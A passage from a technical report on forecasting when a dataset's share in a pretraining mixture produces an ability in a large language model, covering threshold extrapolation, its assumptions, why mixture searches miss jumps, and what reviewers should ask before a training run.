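The relevant end of the range depends on which mistake is worse. A team that wants the ability could double the planned share to 0.08%, just above the range, while a team that wants to avoid it should treat any share above 0.026% as possibly enough to produce it.

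These ranges are too narrow, because they ignore differences between seeds and the possibility that the line bends. The team can estimate the error more realistically by leaving out its largest models and predicting their threshold from the rest. In *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, which fits forecasts for a later stage of training, leaving out the largest of the small runs worsens predictions for models trained with 10²¹ and 10²² FLOPs. With even fewer runs, the fit fails.

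Thresholds from other developers' models are a poor substitute for a team's own grid, because the line Gu and colleagues fitted to 30 such models is too imprecise to locate a threshold.

For simple facts, one run per model size may be enough. To measure their exponent, Gu and colleagues put biographies with different frequencies into the same training run. The most common group appeared 1,000 times as often as the rarest, so they could use the same set to locate thresholds over a 200- to 400-fold range of model sizes. A team testing a skill such as writing a working program would still need to vary the share of relevant data across runs.

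### What the extrapolation assumes

The calculation treats the dataset as a collection of facts that are equally common and equally hard to learn. Real datasets have many thresholds, so a team should forecast a narrow ability, such as recalling one kind of record, rather than a broad one such as "knowledge of chemistry". The theory also assumes that the web text doesn't contain the same facts. If it does, each fact is more common than the dataset's share suggests, and the model may learn it at a lower share. Searching the web text for copies would give a better estimate of how often each fact appears.

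It also assumes that the models have trained for long enough. In the main biography experiments, where both model sizes trained on the same number of tokens, the threshold fell with an exponent of only about 0.6 to 0.8. In the example, an exponent in that range would put the threshold for a 100-billion-parameter model between 0.3% and 0.6%, about ten times higher than the other estimates.

Keeping the tokens per parameter constant helps but doesn't fully solve this. If the target has 100 times as many parameters and trains on 100 times as many tokens, a fact at the target's threshold still appears only a quarter to half as many times over the whole run as a fact at the proxy's threshold. Larger models may need fewer appearances, since earlier work cited by Gu and colleagues found that they memorize faster. To check whether the original runs were long enough, the team can train a few models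 near the threshold for twice as long. If the threshold drops noticeably, the original runs were too short.

The target run's larger batches shouldn't move the threshold much, because Gu and colleagues found that learning depends on how often a fact appears per token, not per training step.

The last assumption is that the exponent stays the same up to the target's size. In the theory, the exponent equals one plus the rate at which the loss on the other data falls with model size. Changing the web text can therefore change the exponent even if the dataset of interest stays the same. In the example, an exponent of 1.35 would lower the threshold to 0.020%.

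For mixture-of-experts models, it isn't clear whether the formula should use total parameters or only those active for each token. Marin's largest model has 535 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion per token, and the choice changes the predicted threshold by a factor of 37 to 57. The theory concerns how much a model can store, which suggests using the total, but the biography experiments didn't include mixture-of-experts models. A team planning to train one should use the same design for its small models and keep the proportion of active parameters fixed.

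### Why an ordinary mixture search would miss the jump

A swarm of small models trained to choose a mixture is unlikely to reveal the threshold unless it is designed to. If the threshold is 10% at 1 billion parameters, the same two exponents imply a threshold of 86% to 91% for the 30-million-parameter proxies in Olmix. Olmix centers its swarm on the natural mixture, in which the dataset's share may be well below 1%, so probably no run would cross the threshold. Marin's swarm has more than 1,000 runs, but its mixtures cover 200 buckets of data, so the average share per bucket is 0.5%.

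Below the threshold, the data look useless or slightly harmful because they replace text that the model could have learned from. The regression therefore predicts no benefit from adding more. Olmix also penalizes mixtures that differ from the natural one, so without a predicted benefit, the search is unlikely to raise the dataset's share.

Having runs on both sides of the threshold would help, but the exponential formula still couldn't follow the jump. Take any two mixtures and move along the straight line between them, with t going from 0 to 1. The predicted loss on a task is

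f(t) = c + exp(u + vt),

where c, u and v are constants. Its second derivative is v²·exp(u + vt), which is never negative, so the curve is convex. The predicted loss halfway along the line can't be higher than the average of the losses at the two ends. Averaging the predictions for many tasks doesn't change this.

Suppose the true losses at the start, middle and end of the line are 3.0, 3.0 and 2.0. If the formula fits both ends exactly, its prediction for the middle is at most 2.5, which is too low by at least 0.5. The best fit to all three points is close to a straight line through 3.17, 2.67 and 2.17. It predicts the same improvement from each half of the increase, although the true loss doesn't change in the first half. A search that balances this predicted improvement against harm to other tasks could choose a share in the middle, which would harm those tasks without improving this one.

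Convexity is useful in an ordinary search, because it lets Chen, Murray and colleagues solve for the best mixture exactly. Decision trees can represent a jump, but only if some of the runs cross it. For a suspected threshold, a team could instead fit an S-shaped curve to the whole grid:

score = F + (G − F)/(1 + (r_thres/r)^k), with r_thres = B/M^s.

F is the score without the ability, G is the score with it, M is model size, and k sets how suddenly the score rises. B and s describe how the threshold changes. Repeating the fit on random resamples of the runs gives a range for the threshold at the planned size.

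### When the test finds nothing

If every model in the grid fails, it may mean that the data won't produce the ability in the large model. There are several other possible explanations, and anyone reviewing the decision to start the run should ask for evidence against each of them.

The developer may not have thought to test for the ability, and a team can't design a grid to look for an ability that nobody has named. In November 2026, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI should expect "further transformative capabilities" as its models' log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki added that it is unclear what those capabilities will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). A reviewer should ask which abilities the team considered and why it left some out. The reviewer should also ask to see how the largest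 grid models' scores on a broad set of individual tasks change with the data, since an average could hide a jump on one task.

An ability may also appear only when the shares of several datasets increase together. For example, a task may require both knowledge of a programming library and an understanding of the mathematics behind it. Increasing the share of data for only one of these might have no effect, so a grid that varies one dataset at a time could miss the ability. The simplest check is to increase all the related datasets together. If the ability appears, the team can remove them one by one to find which are needed. A reviewer should ask for these combined runs at the largest size the compute budget allows, or at least for runs on every pair of datasets that could plausibly interact.

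The grid may also contain no model that reached the threshold. If the ability doesn't appear at 1 billion parameters even with a 40% share, then with an exponent of 1.283, a 100-billion-parameter model should need a share of at least 0.18%. But the exponent can't be estimated from a grid with no successes, and an exponent of 1.5 would lower that limit to 0.067%.

The test may also be too hard for the models in the grid. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, accuracy on benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K stays near chance below about 10²¹ FLOPs, even while the probabilities of correct answers improve smoothly. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens uses only 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. A reviewer should ask for those probabilities and for a positive control, which is a run at each model size where the ability does appear. The team could create one by using an extreme share of the data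 or by repeating a small part of it more often. If the ability doesn't appear even in that run, the grid provides little evidence about the planned share.

Finally, later training may bring out an ability that the pretrained model doesn't show. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites this as one reason models with similar training compute perform so differently. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so the loss can't account for this effect. A reviewer should ask for the grid's results after fine-tuning, which can reveal an ability earlier, and if possible after a small version of the planned later training. The developer should also state the dataset's share at every stage, because a source that makes up 0.04% of the whole run could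 make up several percent of a short final stage.

### Forecasts that developers have published

Before training its largest Delphi model, which has 25 billion parameters, Marin registered a prediction of the final loss. The prediction was based on models that used 300 times less compute, and it was within 0.2% of the result. According to Dial, two later mixture-of-experts runs, with 129 and 67 billion parameters, finished within 1% of their loss targets.

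For the 535-billion-parameter run, the team published an expected score on Paloma, a benchmark that measures how well a model predicts text from many sources. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) calls this a lower bound on performance because the team planned to keep improving the model during training. The forecast is therefore harder to prove wrong, since even a much better result would be consistent with it.

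Developers have also forecast benchmark scores. Marin made two-step forecasts of Delphi's scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K, and Krajewski and colleagues describe a similar forecast for Meta's Llama 3 in 2024. These forecasts cover named abilities, but they predict how scores rise with compute, not how they respond to a change in a dataset's share. No developer appears to have published a forecast of a data-driven threshold in 2025 or 2026, so there are none from those years to check against results.

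An accurate loss forecast can't show whether a model will learn facts from a small part of the mixture, because learning them barely changes the total loss. An invented biography is about 100 tokens long and contains about 46 bits of detail, so learning it completely lowers the loss by about 0.3 nats per token of biography text. If biographies make up 0.04% of the mixture, the average loss falls by about 0.00013 nats. An error of 0.2% on a loss of 2 is 0.004 nats, about 30 times as large. The Delphi forecast would have looked just as accurate whether the model had learned every such fact or none.

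Loss trends can also change abruptly between models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzes 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. Their loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. A forecast based on the earlier trend would have badly underestimated the later improvement. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so training on more code could account for part of the change. Dial gives a similar reason for not comparing the losses of Marin's two earlier runs, since the mixture for the 67-billion-parameter model contained more code.

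Researchers have had some success at predicting abilities once training is under way. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) uses an early sign, an attention component that looks back at the previous token, to predict when a model will learn to continue a sequence from earlier in the text. In four of five public series of models, this sign gave an earlier warning than a threshold on the loss. One registered prediction failed because both the early sign and the loss did better than expected, but three others held for both OLMo-1 and OLMo-2. In OLMo-1, the sign was present after 8 billion tokens and the ability after 12 billion. A developer could use such a warning to pause a run, but not to choose the data before the run starts.
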